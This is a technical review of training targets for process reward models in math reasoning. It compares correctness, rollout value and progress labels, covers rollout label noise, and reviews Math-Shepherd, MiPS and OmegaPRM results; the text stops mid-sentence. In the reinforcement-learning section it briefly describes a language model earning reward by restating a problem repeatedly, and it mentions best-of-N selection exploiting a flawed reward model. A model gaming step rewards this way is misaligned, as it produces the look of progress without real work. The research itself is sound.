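# Correctness, rollout value or progress: what experiments show about training targets for step rewards

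## What a step score can estimate and how it is tested

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers use the scores to find mistakes, choose among several attempts at a problem, steer an attempt while the language model is still writing it, and train the language model further. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single score to a whole solution and learns from whether final answers were right. Under the formal definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), a PRM divides a solution into pieces and assigns a number to each, so an ORM is the trivial case with one piece.

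The boundary between steps is a convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used solutions with one step per line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, split solutions at blank lines. Luo, Liu and colleagues, who built the OmegaPRM method for collecting training data (*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, 2024), let any run of consecutive tokens count as a step and aimed for about 16 pieces per solution. They had noticed that many rule-based steps in an earlier dataset did not form coherent units of meaning.

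An ORM is easier to train because a program can check final answers, but Lightman and colleagues give two reasons to score steps. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling the whole solution wrong gives a reward model very little information, while labeling the faulty step shows where the mistake is. They also argue that step labels reward reasoning that people endorse, which matters if one cares how a model reaches its answers.

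Another reason is that models can reach right answers by bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained one model on final answers only and another to imitate human-written solutions to grade-school word problems. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with the right answer, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. Disagreement among annotators leaves wide margins around both figures, but checking only final answers cannot reveal this kind of gap.

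### Three targets

A PRM learns from labels on steps, and there are at least three different quantities that a label can stand for.

The first quantity a step score can estimate is correctness. The label c(t) is 1 if step t is valid and 0 if it is not. These labels usually stop at the first error or stay 0 from there on, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that follows logically from a wrong one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) gives this reason for recording only the position of the first wrong step.

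In practice, human correctness labels don't match the definition exactly. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues looked for the first "major mistake", which included any step the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Applying this rule partly means judging how the solution would have to continue. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, neutral or negative for PRM800K, OpenAI's public set of about 800,000 step labels. The steps come from solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems. A positive step had to be correct and advance the solution, while a correct step that made no progress was neutral. The researchers ended up counting neutral steps as positive, which makes the labels close to plain correctness labels.

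Rollout value is the second target. A rollout is a continuation of a partial solution to a final answer, sampled from a language model, and the model that produces the rollouts is the completer. Let Q(t) be the probability that the completer reaches the right answer when it starts from the problem and steps 1 to t. Nobody can observe Q(t) directly, so researchers sample N rollouts, count the K that succeed, and use K/N as the estimate, a procedure also known as Monte Carlo estimation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer and derived two labels from the same rollouts:

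- hard label: 1 if K ≥ 1, otherwise 0
- soft label: K/N

They used eight rollouts per step. They trained on the hard labels mostly for convenience, since a language model can learn a yes-or-no label as a choice between two tokens.

A step's value depends on the completer as well as on the step itself. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split a PRM's prediction error into the error in predicting the completer's success rate and the difference between that success rate and the success rate of the model the PRM is later used with. When they compared predictions with the actual success of a weaker model on problems with images, the predictions were too high on average. Correctness labels don't have the second source of error, because whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

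The third target is progress, the change in value that a step brings about:

A(t) = Q(t) − Q(t−1)

Here Q(0) is the success rate from the bare question. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of a step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed that step rewards should measure this advantage, provided that the success rates come from a "prover", a model distinct from the one being improved. They argue that in reinforcement learning, an advantage computed from the improving model's own success rates adds nothing to a reward based only on correct answers.

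### One step, eight rollouts

An invented example shows how far the three targets diverge. The problem is "Ana is three times as old as Ben, and in ten years their ages will add up to 60. How old is Ben?" In the solution so far, Ben's age is written as b and Ana's as 3b. From this point, six of eight rollouts reach the right answer, 10. There are three candidates for the next step.

Candidate 1 restates the question: "We need Ben's age, given the sum in ten years." Candidate 2 sets up the right equation, (3b + 10) + (b + 10) = 60. Candidate 3 adds the ten years only once and writes 3b + b + 10 = 60. This gives an age of 12.5, which the completer flags as odd in two of eight rollouts before correcting the equation.

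| Candidate step | Rollouts that succeed | Correctness | Hard label | Soft label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2. Sets up the right equation | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3. Makes a slip | 2 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Scoring steps by correctness identifies errors, but a correct step that only repeats earlier work gets the same score as the step that solves the problem. This is fine for a teacher checking homework, but a search procedure needs to distinguish such steps when choosing which line of reasoning to continue.

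The hard labels do not separate the candidates, which is the likely outcome if the true chance of recovering from the wrong step is one in four. All eight rollouts then fail only about 10% of the time (0.75 to the eighth power), so the wrong step gets a 1 about 90% of the time. Even at a recovery rate of 5%, it would get a 1 about a third of the time. More rollouts make this mislabeling more likely, since each adds another chance of recovery.

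Soft labels rank the candidates sensibly, but the restatement gets 0.75 for work that earlier steps did. Soft labels also depend on the difficulty of the problem. If the completer succeeds once in eight attempts on a much harder question, both before and after a flawless step, that step gets 0.125, half the score of the slip above. Zhang and colleagues object to soft labels because, they argue, low scores on fully correct steps obscure the distinction a PRM is supposed to learn.

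Progress removes the credit a step inherits from earlier steps, so the restatement scores 0 and the slip gets a clearly negative score. But progress can't distinguish good steps from empty ones when the completer already succeeds eight times out of eight, because the necessary next step then scores 0, as a restatement would. Further errors also score 0 once an earlier error has brought the success rate down to zero. Progress is also the difference between two noisy estimates. At a true success rate of 0.75, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.22. A measured gain of 0.25 could therefore easily arise by chance between two prefixes of equal worth.

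*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats cases like candidate 3 as false positives, meaning wrong steps that are rewarded because the model later corrects itself. It calls the opposite error, a sound step marked down because the model later fails, a false negative. Both terms assume that the label was meant to measure correctness. As an estimate of value, 0.25 is accurate for the slip, because a solver like this one recovers from it a quarter of the time.

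### Targets and label sources

What a label should measure and how it is produced are separate choices. Labels come mainly from human annotators, from a language model prompted to check each step, and from rollouts. Humans and judging models normally label correctness and rollouts normally estimate value, but rollouts can also be used to label correctness. Luo and colleagues, for example, call the share of successful rollouts a "correctness level" and hold that, leaving false positives aside, a partial solution should count as correct if any rollout from it succeeds.

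Researchers can also train a model to estimate value without rollouts. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM to predict, after every step, whether the finished solution would be right. Its step scores nevertheless agreed more closely with human correctness labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset of simple problems, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model has learned exactly the quantity its labels represent.

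Experiments often change the training target and the source of the labels together, along with other variables. A comparison of PRM800K with a set of rollout labels typically varies who labelled the steps, which problems they came from, which model wrote the solutions and how many labels there are. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found a PRM trained on PRM800K largely useless for selecting among solutions written by Google's PaLM 2, and suspected that the cause was the mismatch between those solutions and the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset. If they were right, using correctness as the target did not cause the failure. A more controlled design has a judge and a completer label the same solutions, though the labeller still changes along with the target. The most controlled design derives hard, soft and progress labels from one set of rollouts,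 so that only the target differs.

The term "PRM" adds to the confusion because it names models trained for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for models that judge the current step, and call those that estimate future success "value models". Qiao and colleagues define a PRM as an estimator of future success. Gadetsky and colleagues use the term in the correctness sense and note that others use it in the value sense. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows for "correctness, plausibility, or progress", and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) observes that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of success when one reads their scores as probabilities of a correct final answer. Outside mathematics, *AgentPRM* (2025) combines "promise", which means value, with progress in its step rewards for software agents. It seems best to use "PRM" for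 any trained model that scores steps and to state the target each time.

### Four uses of step scores

In first-error detection, the model must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. ProcessBench is the best-known benchmark for this task. A common method is to pick the first step whose score falls below a threshold. Correctness scores fit the task by definition, but a value score can fall below the threshold on a correct step because the problem is hard.

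Best-of-N selection tests how well a reward model picks among complete solutions. The researcher samples N solutions to a problem, picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and checks its final answer. N has ranged from 8 in the work of Zhang and colleagues to 1,860 in that of Lightman and colleagues. The standard baseline is the majority vote, which picks the most common final answer and uses no reward model. The weighted vote combines the two methods by adding up the reward model's scores for all solutions that share an answer and picking the answer with the largest total. All three methods are judged only by the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step counts as a success. A reward model that correctly gives such a solution a low score may therefore do worse on this test.

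Step-by-step search uses the scores before a solution is complete. In the beam search of Snell and colleagues, the language model writes N candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The model then samples M next steps from each, and the cycle repeats. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four partial solutions and samples four continuations of each. Because the search compares steps from different partial solutions, a step can rank high on credit inherited from earlier steps. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, ranking by value keeps a step that lowered its solution's chances by 0.05 and drops one that raised its solution's chances by 0.20, because the first started from a better position. They propose adding a weighted progress term to the value.

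Step scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes solutions and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each step instead of one at the end of the solution. Defects in the target do more harm in this use than in the others, because the language model adapts to them. If training simply added up the step scores, restating the age problem four times before starting any work would earn 3.0 points with soft labels, 4.0 with correctness labels and none with progress.

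### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, so it requires a rule for aggregating the step scores. The three common rules take the minimum of the step scores, their product, or the score of the last step. These rules can rank solutions differently, even very short ones.

| | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.70, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
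| Solution B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The minimum picks B, because A contains the lowest-scoring step. The product picks A because B has four middling scores to multiply where A has three, and the last step picks A because A ends on a higher score. The product penalises length in general, since ten steps at 0.95 each come to 0.60. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against longer solutions, but it hardly mattered in their own test. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the product found a right answer for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%.

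The rule for combining step scores should follow from what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues use the same arithmetic to detect the first error. They calculate the probability that it occurs at step t as the product of the scores before t, times one minus the score at t. But under the labelling scheme of Uesato and colleagues, a 1 means that all steps so far are correct, so the last score is already the probability that the whole solution is correct, and multiplying the scores would count doubt about early steps more than once.

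When step scores are value estimates, the last step's score is the natural choice for scoring a whole solution. A low value early on may only mean that the problem is hard, and the estimates at successive steps overlap heavily, so Zhang and colleagues advise against multiplying them or taking their minimum. Snell and colleagues, who trained their PRM on rollouts, found that using the last score worked best of the rules they tried. At the final step, however, there are no later steps to predict, so a value model does the same job there as an ORM.

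Progress scores can be negative, which makes a product meaningless: two bad steps would multiply to a positive number. Their minimum marks the sharpest drop in the solution, which is useful for locating an error. Adding them up is the obvious way to score a whole solution, but the intermediate values cancel:

A(1) + A(2) + … + A(T) = Q(T) − Q(0)

Q(0) is the same for every attempt at a given problem, so if the estimates were exact, summed progress would rank finished solutions in the same order as the last value. Choosing between value and progress could then matter only when single steps receive rewards or when a search chooses between unfinished solutions.

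## How well rollout labels match human judgements of steps

The simplest way to test rollout labels, before training a reward model, is to check whether they agree with human judgements of the same steps. For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and then had several completers label the same steps through rollouts. With a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard label agreed with the human label 86% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%, at least nine points above earlier automatic methods that matched each step against reference solutions.

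With only 160 steps, the margin of error around 86% is about five points either way. The completer had also trained on the questions in the check, because its training data, MetaMATH, is an expanded version of the GSM8K training set. When the researchers left those questions out of a completer's training data, its labels matched the human ones much less closely, and they concluded that a completer should learn the questions beforehand. That is feasible when labelling a fixed training set, but 86% is too optimistic for problems the completer has never seen.

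The researchers found that hard labels agreed less with human labels when they used more than four rollouts, and they attributed the drop to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

A step's hard label is 1 if any rollout from it succeeds, so more rollouts make a wrong step more likely to get a 1. If the completer repairs a wrong step 5% of the time, the step has a 19% chance of getting a 1 with four rollouts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Its soft label, the fraction of rollouts that succeed, approaches 0.05 as the number of rollouts grows. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same problem with hard labels in data with 16 rollouts per step, where many steps with only a few successes had positive labels.

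Extra rollouts do help when a problem is so hard that the completer solves it from a correct step only 5% of the time. Four rollouts would then all fail 81% of the time, giving the correct step a 0, while 64 would almost always include a success. Adding rollouts therefore reduces false negatives but increases false positives. GSM8K is easy for a large completer that has already trained on the questions, so few correct steps there needed more than four rollouts, and the extra ones probably did little except make wrong steps more likely to be labelled correct.

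### Repaired errors and unfinished solutions

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, give an example of a false positive. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. A partial solution correctly writes 133 as (x + y)(x − y), but then takes the factors to be 13 and 10. A weak completer continues with these factors, gets fractions for x and y, and reaches a wrong answer, so the step is labelled 0. A strong completer rejects the factors because x and y must be whole numbers, tries 19 and 7 instead, and reaches the right answer, 205, so the same wrong step is labelled 1.

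Completers can also reach the right answer without correcting the mistake, either by guessing or by making a second mistake that cancels the first. Wang, Liu and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones to discourage guessing when they built their dataset. False negatives occur when a step is correct but the completer can't solve the rest of the problem.

In a much larger audit, *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that which error is more common depends on how hard the problem is for the completer. The audit used the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, for which humans had marked the first wrong step, if any. Four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each produced eight rollouts per step. The first step from which all eight failed counted as that completer's estimate of the first error. Each completer also attempted every question 16 times from scratch, to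 measure how often it could solve the question.

On questions that a completer rarely solved, its estimate of the error's location tended to be too early, so most wrong labels were false negatives. Estimates that came too late, after the completer had repaired the real error, were concentrated on questions the model usually solved for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the stronger of the two models that the paper discusses in detail, but were spread more evenly for Llama 3.1 8B. Labels were more accurate overall on questions the completer could solve, but even there, when rollouts detected an error, they often placed it somewhat late.

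Ding and colleagues put the share of noisy data at 56.2% with the Llama model as completer and 51.8% with the Qwen model. These figures can be consistent with 86% agreement because ProcessBench includes problems up to olympiad level and the standard is stricter, since an error located one step late counts as noise. Errors also accumulate across steps. If each label were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, all the labels in a flawless six-step solution would be right only 40% of the time.

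### Stronger completers

A stronger completer should produce fewer false negatives because it can finish more problems, but it also repairs more errors, which can make wrong steps look correct. The evidence on the net effect is mixed. The *Athena* check used 50 problems from PRM800K and eight rollouts per step. Labels from two 7-billion-parameter completers were 78.2% and 80.1% accurate, while labels from two completers with at least 70 billion parameters were 83.4% and 84.7% accurate.

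In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels on a subset of the PRM800K test data and found no such benefit from size. They also report that large deviations from human labels persist regardless of the sampling budget. The last column below shows agreement after a correction that the next part of this section explains.

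| Completer | Agreement with human labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, base | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, instruct | 66.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% |

The smallest mathematics models did better than a general-purpose model about twenty times their size. It is unclear why these figures are so much lower than *Athena*'s, since both audits drew on PRM800K, but the mix of right and wrong steps in each sample may matter a lot. *Athena* reports that 88% of the labels in PRM800K are positive or neutral. On a sample with that mix, marking every step correct would score 88%, higher than any single completer in either audit. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of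 whether rollouts can find errors.

The trade-off is most extreme when the completer is a model trained to reason at length and check its own work. *Athena* used one such model, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, as its strong completer. More than 98% of steps were labelled correct, because the model usually reached the right answer even after a wrong step.

Comparing two completers can also expose errors in rollout labels without any human labels. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used two completers to label 1,000 solutions containing long, self-correcting reasoning. The completers were of similar size and had trained on the same examples, yet they gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. A step is either correct or not, so one completer must be wrong whenever the two disagree. Their average error rate as judges of correctness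 is therefore at least 10.5%, and any errors they share would raise it further.

### What correcting the labels gains

Disagreements between completers are useful for filtering labels. When *Athena* kept only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agreed, label accuracy rose to between 93.8% and 95.2%. Pairing two weak completers gave 82.3%, and pairing two strong ones gave 85.6%. We would expect this if weak and strong completers err in opposite directions. However, filtering removes the disputed steps from the training data, and these may be the ones a PRM most needs to learn from. It can also discard much of the data. Zhang and colleagues kept only about 40% of their solutions when they required rollouts and a judging model to agree on where the error was.

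Ding and colleagues clean the labels using only the completer itself:

- They leave out questions that the completer rarely solves, where false negatives are concentrated.
- They accept solutions with the right final answer as fully correct and spend rollouts only on solutions with a wrong one.
- They give soft labels to the two steps before the apparent error, because rollouts tend to locate errors late.
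- They divide these soft labels by the completer's success rate on the bare question, up to a maximum of 1. If the completer solves a question half the time and succeeds in three of eight rollouts after a step, the label is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75.

With this method, the share of noisy data fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Some of that drop presumably comes from leaving out hard questions. The researchers acknowledge that rollouts can't deal with one kind of noise, wrong steps in solutions that end in the right answer.

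The cleaner labels also produced better PRMs. The paper's fairest comparison uses 100,000 training samples with and without cleaning, and adds supervision from a stronger judging model in both cases. Cleaning raised the F1 score on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on faulty and on flawless solutions, from 52.5 to 60.8. Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.3%. The 39.2-point gain in the paper's abstract is a worse measure of the effect of cleaning, because its baseline is a language model that had never been trained as a PRM.

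Xie and colleagues try to reduce false positives by having a judging model check whether each successful rollout explicitly revises the step in question. If it does, they count the rollout as a failure for that step before computing the hard label. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose for all seven completers, as the table shows, but about three in ten labels still disagreed. Agreement rose most for the general-purpose models, which suggests that repaired errors had been a bigger problem for them.

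In a second stage, the researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels. Where a label differs strongly from the PRM's prediction, they replace it with that prediction, and then they train again. They train all three PRMs below on the same 128,000 solutions.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the judge's correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
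| After repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The corrections greatly improved error detection. In answer selection, the PRM did worse than a majority vote (75.8%) before the corrections and matched it afterwards. Nearly half of the gain in F1 came from the relabelling stage, which used no new human labels and no judge. A PRM can apparently average out some of the noise in its training data, so label accuracy doesn't fully determine the model's accuracy.

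These gains are hard to attribute to noise reduction alone, because the corrections also change what the labels measure. Discounting repaired rollouts turns an estimate of value into something closer to a correctness label. Dividing by the initial success rate compares the solution's current chance of success with its chance at the start, which makes the label closer to a measure of progress. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) use a similar ratio in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They had examined 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some of the steps humans had marked wrong still led to successful rollouts.

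### When disagreement is an error

The human labels in these audits are imperfect. The annotators for PRM800K knew the right final answer, so their judgements weren't fully independent of the outcome. Lightman and colleagues also instructed them to label a step negative if it contained a computation that was hard to verify, even if it was correct. A rollout label of 1 for such a step would count as a false positive.

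People also disagree about where a solution goes wrong. On 18 physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairwise agreement between annotators was 86% on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% allowing a difference of one step. Mathematics may be easier to annotate, but some of the mismatch in the SCAN audit could still come from uncertainty about where the error is.

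Whether a rollout label is wrong depends on whether it was meant to measure correctness or value. A soft label can be an accurate estimate of value even after a wrong step, like the 0.25 for the slip in the age problem. The 21% of steps on which two completers disagreed need not involve any mistake either, because the completers may really differ in their chances of success. Hard labels are harder to defend because a 1 can stand for a success rate of 5% or of 100%, which makes it a crude estimate of value as well as an unreliable sign of correctness.

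An audit of value labels would need a different reference, such as a large new batch of rollouts from the same completer, and the main concern would be sampling error. To address this error, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM to predict a range of plausible success rates that fits the observed count of successes, instead of treating K/N as the exact rate. Compared with a standard PRM trained on the same data, theirs improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the underlying model, without losing its ability to detect errors. Their selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't come from the treatment of labels alone.

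Even accurate value labels can be of little use for training. The labels from the reasoning model that marked 98% of steps as correct may accurately reflect its ability to recover from errors, but a PRM can learn very little from them because almost all are 1. Soft labels from this model would be more informative only if it recovered from some errors less reliably than from others.

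## Answer-selection experiments with Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM

A PRM trained on noisy labels can still pick good answers, and the researchers who introduced rollout labels judged them mainly by how well the resulting PRMs did this. They took the test from Lightman and colleagues, who had used human correctness labels. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4, the generator, wrote 1,860 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and a reward model picked one per problem. The PRM trained on PRM800K picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

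The 500 problems are a random sample of the MATH test set. Lightman and colleagues moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data, and later researchers adopted the 500 as a standard benchmark, MATH500. Most of the results below come from this benchmark.

The PRM and the ORM in this comparison were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set held 100 random solutions per problem. The PRM's training set, PRM800K, is about a tenth of that size and far from random, because annotators mostly saw "convincing" failures. These are solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer.

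To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with their large PRM in place of the human annotators. A small generator wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained small reward models on these solutions using step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the same PRM, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best selection at every training-set size. Whole-solution labels came second, ahead of final-answer checks, because they do not reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning. This is good evidence that correctness labels on steps beat outcome labels, even when only final answers count. The experiment did not test rollout value.

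### Math-Shepherd's results

For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues built a much larger training set without human annotators. They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They then used Llemma 7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, as the completer to generate eight rollouts from every step.

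The reward model was a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model for GSM8K and the 34-billion-parameter Llemma for MATH, both trained on hard labels. Each of three generators produced 256 solutions per problem, and a solution's score was the lowest of its step scores. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly, averaged over three rounds of sampling.

| Generator | Benchmark | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by PRM |
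|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| Llemma 34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Llemma 34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat both the ORM and the majority vote in all six rows. Its lead over the ORM was 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH500, where the ORM did little better than the vote, or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the lead is smaller on GSM8K because its solutions have fewer steps, so a single label per solution loses less information.

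The ORM and the PRM learned from solutions sampled in the same way, and all their labels came from checking final answers. The comparison is therefore fairly direct evidence that estimating value at intermediate steps provides useful information beyond checking the finished solution. However, the PRM's labels required eight rollouts per step, while the ORM's required none.

How well the PRM selects solutions also depends on its size relative to the generator. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates when the generator and the reward model both had 70 billion parameters, but fell when both had 7 billion. A small reward model choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than a majority vote. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

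### Why Math-Shepherd beat PRM800K

Wang and colleagues also report that a PRM trained on their data was better at selecting among LLaMA 2 70B's solutions to MATH problems than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They plot the results against the number of candidate solutions but do not give a number for the gap.

The researchers offered two explanations for rollout value's apparent advantage over correctness as a training target, and did not conclude that it was the better target. PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models in the test, and their own dataset is four times as large. The fourfold figure roughly matches the MATH part of their data, which has 270,000 solutions, 3.6 times the 75,000 in PRM800K. In discussing limitations, they accept that the difference between the solutions may have made PRM800K unsuitable for their generators, and they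 leave a full comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

The mismatch explanation has some independent support. Snell and colleagues found PRM800K of little use with PaLM 2. They report that even best-of-N selection easily exploited a PRM trained on it, picking solutions with high scores but wrong answers. When they trained a PRM on rollouts from their own model instead, it consistently beat an ORM. But this switch changed the target and the labeller as well as the solutions, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

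In *Math-Shepherd*, a PRM based on Mistral 7B initially beat the majority vote on MATH500, by 37.3% to 35.1%. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, the same PRM lost to the vote, by 41.1% to 42.3%. Rollout labels can thus also lose their advantage when the generator's solutions move away from those the PRM was trained on.

With other models, the ranking of the two datasets reverses. *More Bang for the Buck* (2025) tests a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K and a PRM of the same size trained by the Math-Shepherd method. With 64 candidates per MATH problem, the PRM800K model reached 51.2% and the Math-Shepherd model 46.2%. The two may not have started from the same base model, so this comparison isolates the effect of the training target no better than the original one did. A 72-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd model reached 60.4% in the same test. That is 14 points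 above the smaller Math-Shepherd model, almost three times the gap between the two datasets, so a difference in base models could easily be mistaken for a difference in labels.

### A parallel experiment with soft labels

In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same labelling method, which they called MiPS (model-induced process supervision). They used Google's PaLM 2 models, trained their PRM on soft labels and tested it on mathematics and short programming tasks. It beat an ORM by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on the programming tasks.

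On MATH it still did somewhat worse than a majority vote. The researchers suspect that their reward model, based on the smaller PaLM 2-S, was too weak to judge the solutions of the larger PaLM 2-L. This agrees with the finding in *Math-Shepherd* about small reward models and large generators.

These gains depend on an unusual way of scoring solutions, by the maximum of the step scores. With the minimum or the product instead, the PRM did worse than the ORM. A weak completer often fails from correct steps, so low labels are less trustworthy than high ones. The drawback of using the maximum is that a solution with one excellent step and one fatal mistake could get a high score.

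They also tested both label types under both rules on GSM8K, using three 7-billion-parameter models. Two of these had additional training on MetaMATH.

| Label and scoring rule | Llemma | Llemma with MetaMATH | Mistral with MetaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, maximum | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft label, minimum | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard label, maximum | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard label, minimum | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

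In all three models, soft labels did better than hard labels when a solution was scored by its maximum step score, and worse when it was scored by its minimum. Wang and colleagues, who used the minimum for *Math-Shepherd*, had found no substantial difference between the two label types. An experiment with only one scoring rule could therefore favor either label type or show no clear difference.

### How OmegaPRM collects its labels

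*Math-Shepherd* and MiPS both run rollouts from every step, which takes a lot of compute. With k rollouts per step, a solution of M steps needs kM rollouts. Luo and colleagues designed OmegaPRM to use fewer rollouts per solution and get more labels from each rollout.

The saving within a solution comes from a binary search for the first error. The search starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and proceeds as follows:

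1. Sample k rollouts from the midpoint of the solution.
2. If at least one reaches the right answer, assume that the first half is correct and look for the error in the second half. If all fail, look in the first half.
3. Split the chosen half in the same way, and continue until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

In the paper's example, the first rollouts start after step 4, and a quarter of them succeed, so the search moves to later steps. Half of the rollouts that start after step 6 succeed, and none that start after step 7 do, so the search treats step 7 as the first error. It also keeps the three success rates as labels.

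The number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM, where M is the number of steps in the solution and k is the number of rollouts run from each step checked. With 16 steps and eight rollouts per check, this takes about 32 rollouts, compared with 128 for labelling every step.

The search assumes that the completer never repairs a mistake and never fails from a correct prefix. Suppose the real mistake is at step 3 and the completer recovers from it a quarter of the time. Eight rollouts from step 4 then include at least one success about 90% of the time, and the search moves into the wrong half. It never samples from steps 1 to 3, so it misses the drop in value at step 3, which labelling every step would have recorded. To limit such errors, Luo and colleagues first have the model attempt each question 32 times and drop the questions it always or never solves.

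OmegaPRM also saves computation by keeping its rollouts. Other methods discard them after counting successes, but OmegaPRM stores them in a tree whose nodes are partial solutions, each with its success rate. If some rollouts from a node succeed and others fail, a failed one probably contains a mistake made after that node. OmegaPRM can run another binary search on that failed rollout, which adds new nodes and rollouts to the tree. The process stops after 100 searches per question or when no candidate rollouts remain.

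The order of these searches matters because there are far more candidates than the budget allows. OmegaPRM favours wrong answers that grew out of promising prefixes, an idea that Luo and colleagues took from the "convincing" wrong solutions in PRM800K. If v is the success rate of the prefix, the priority of a rollout is

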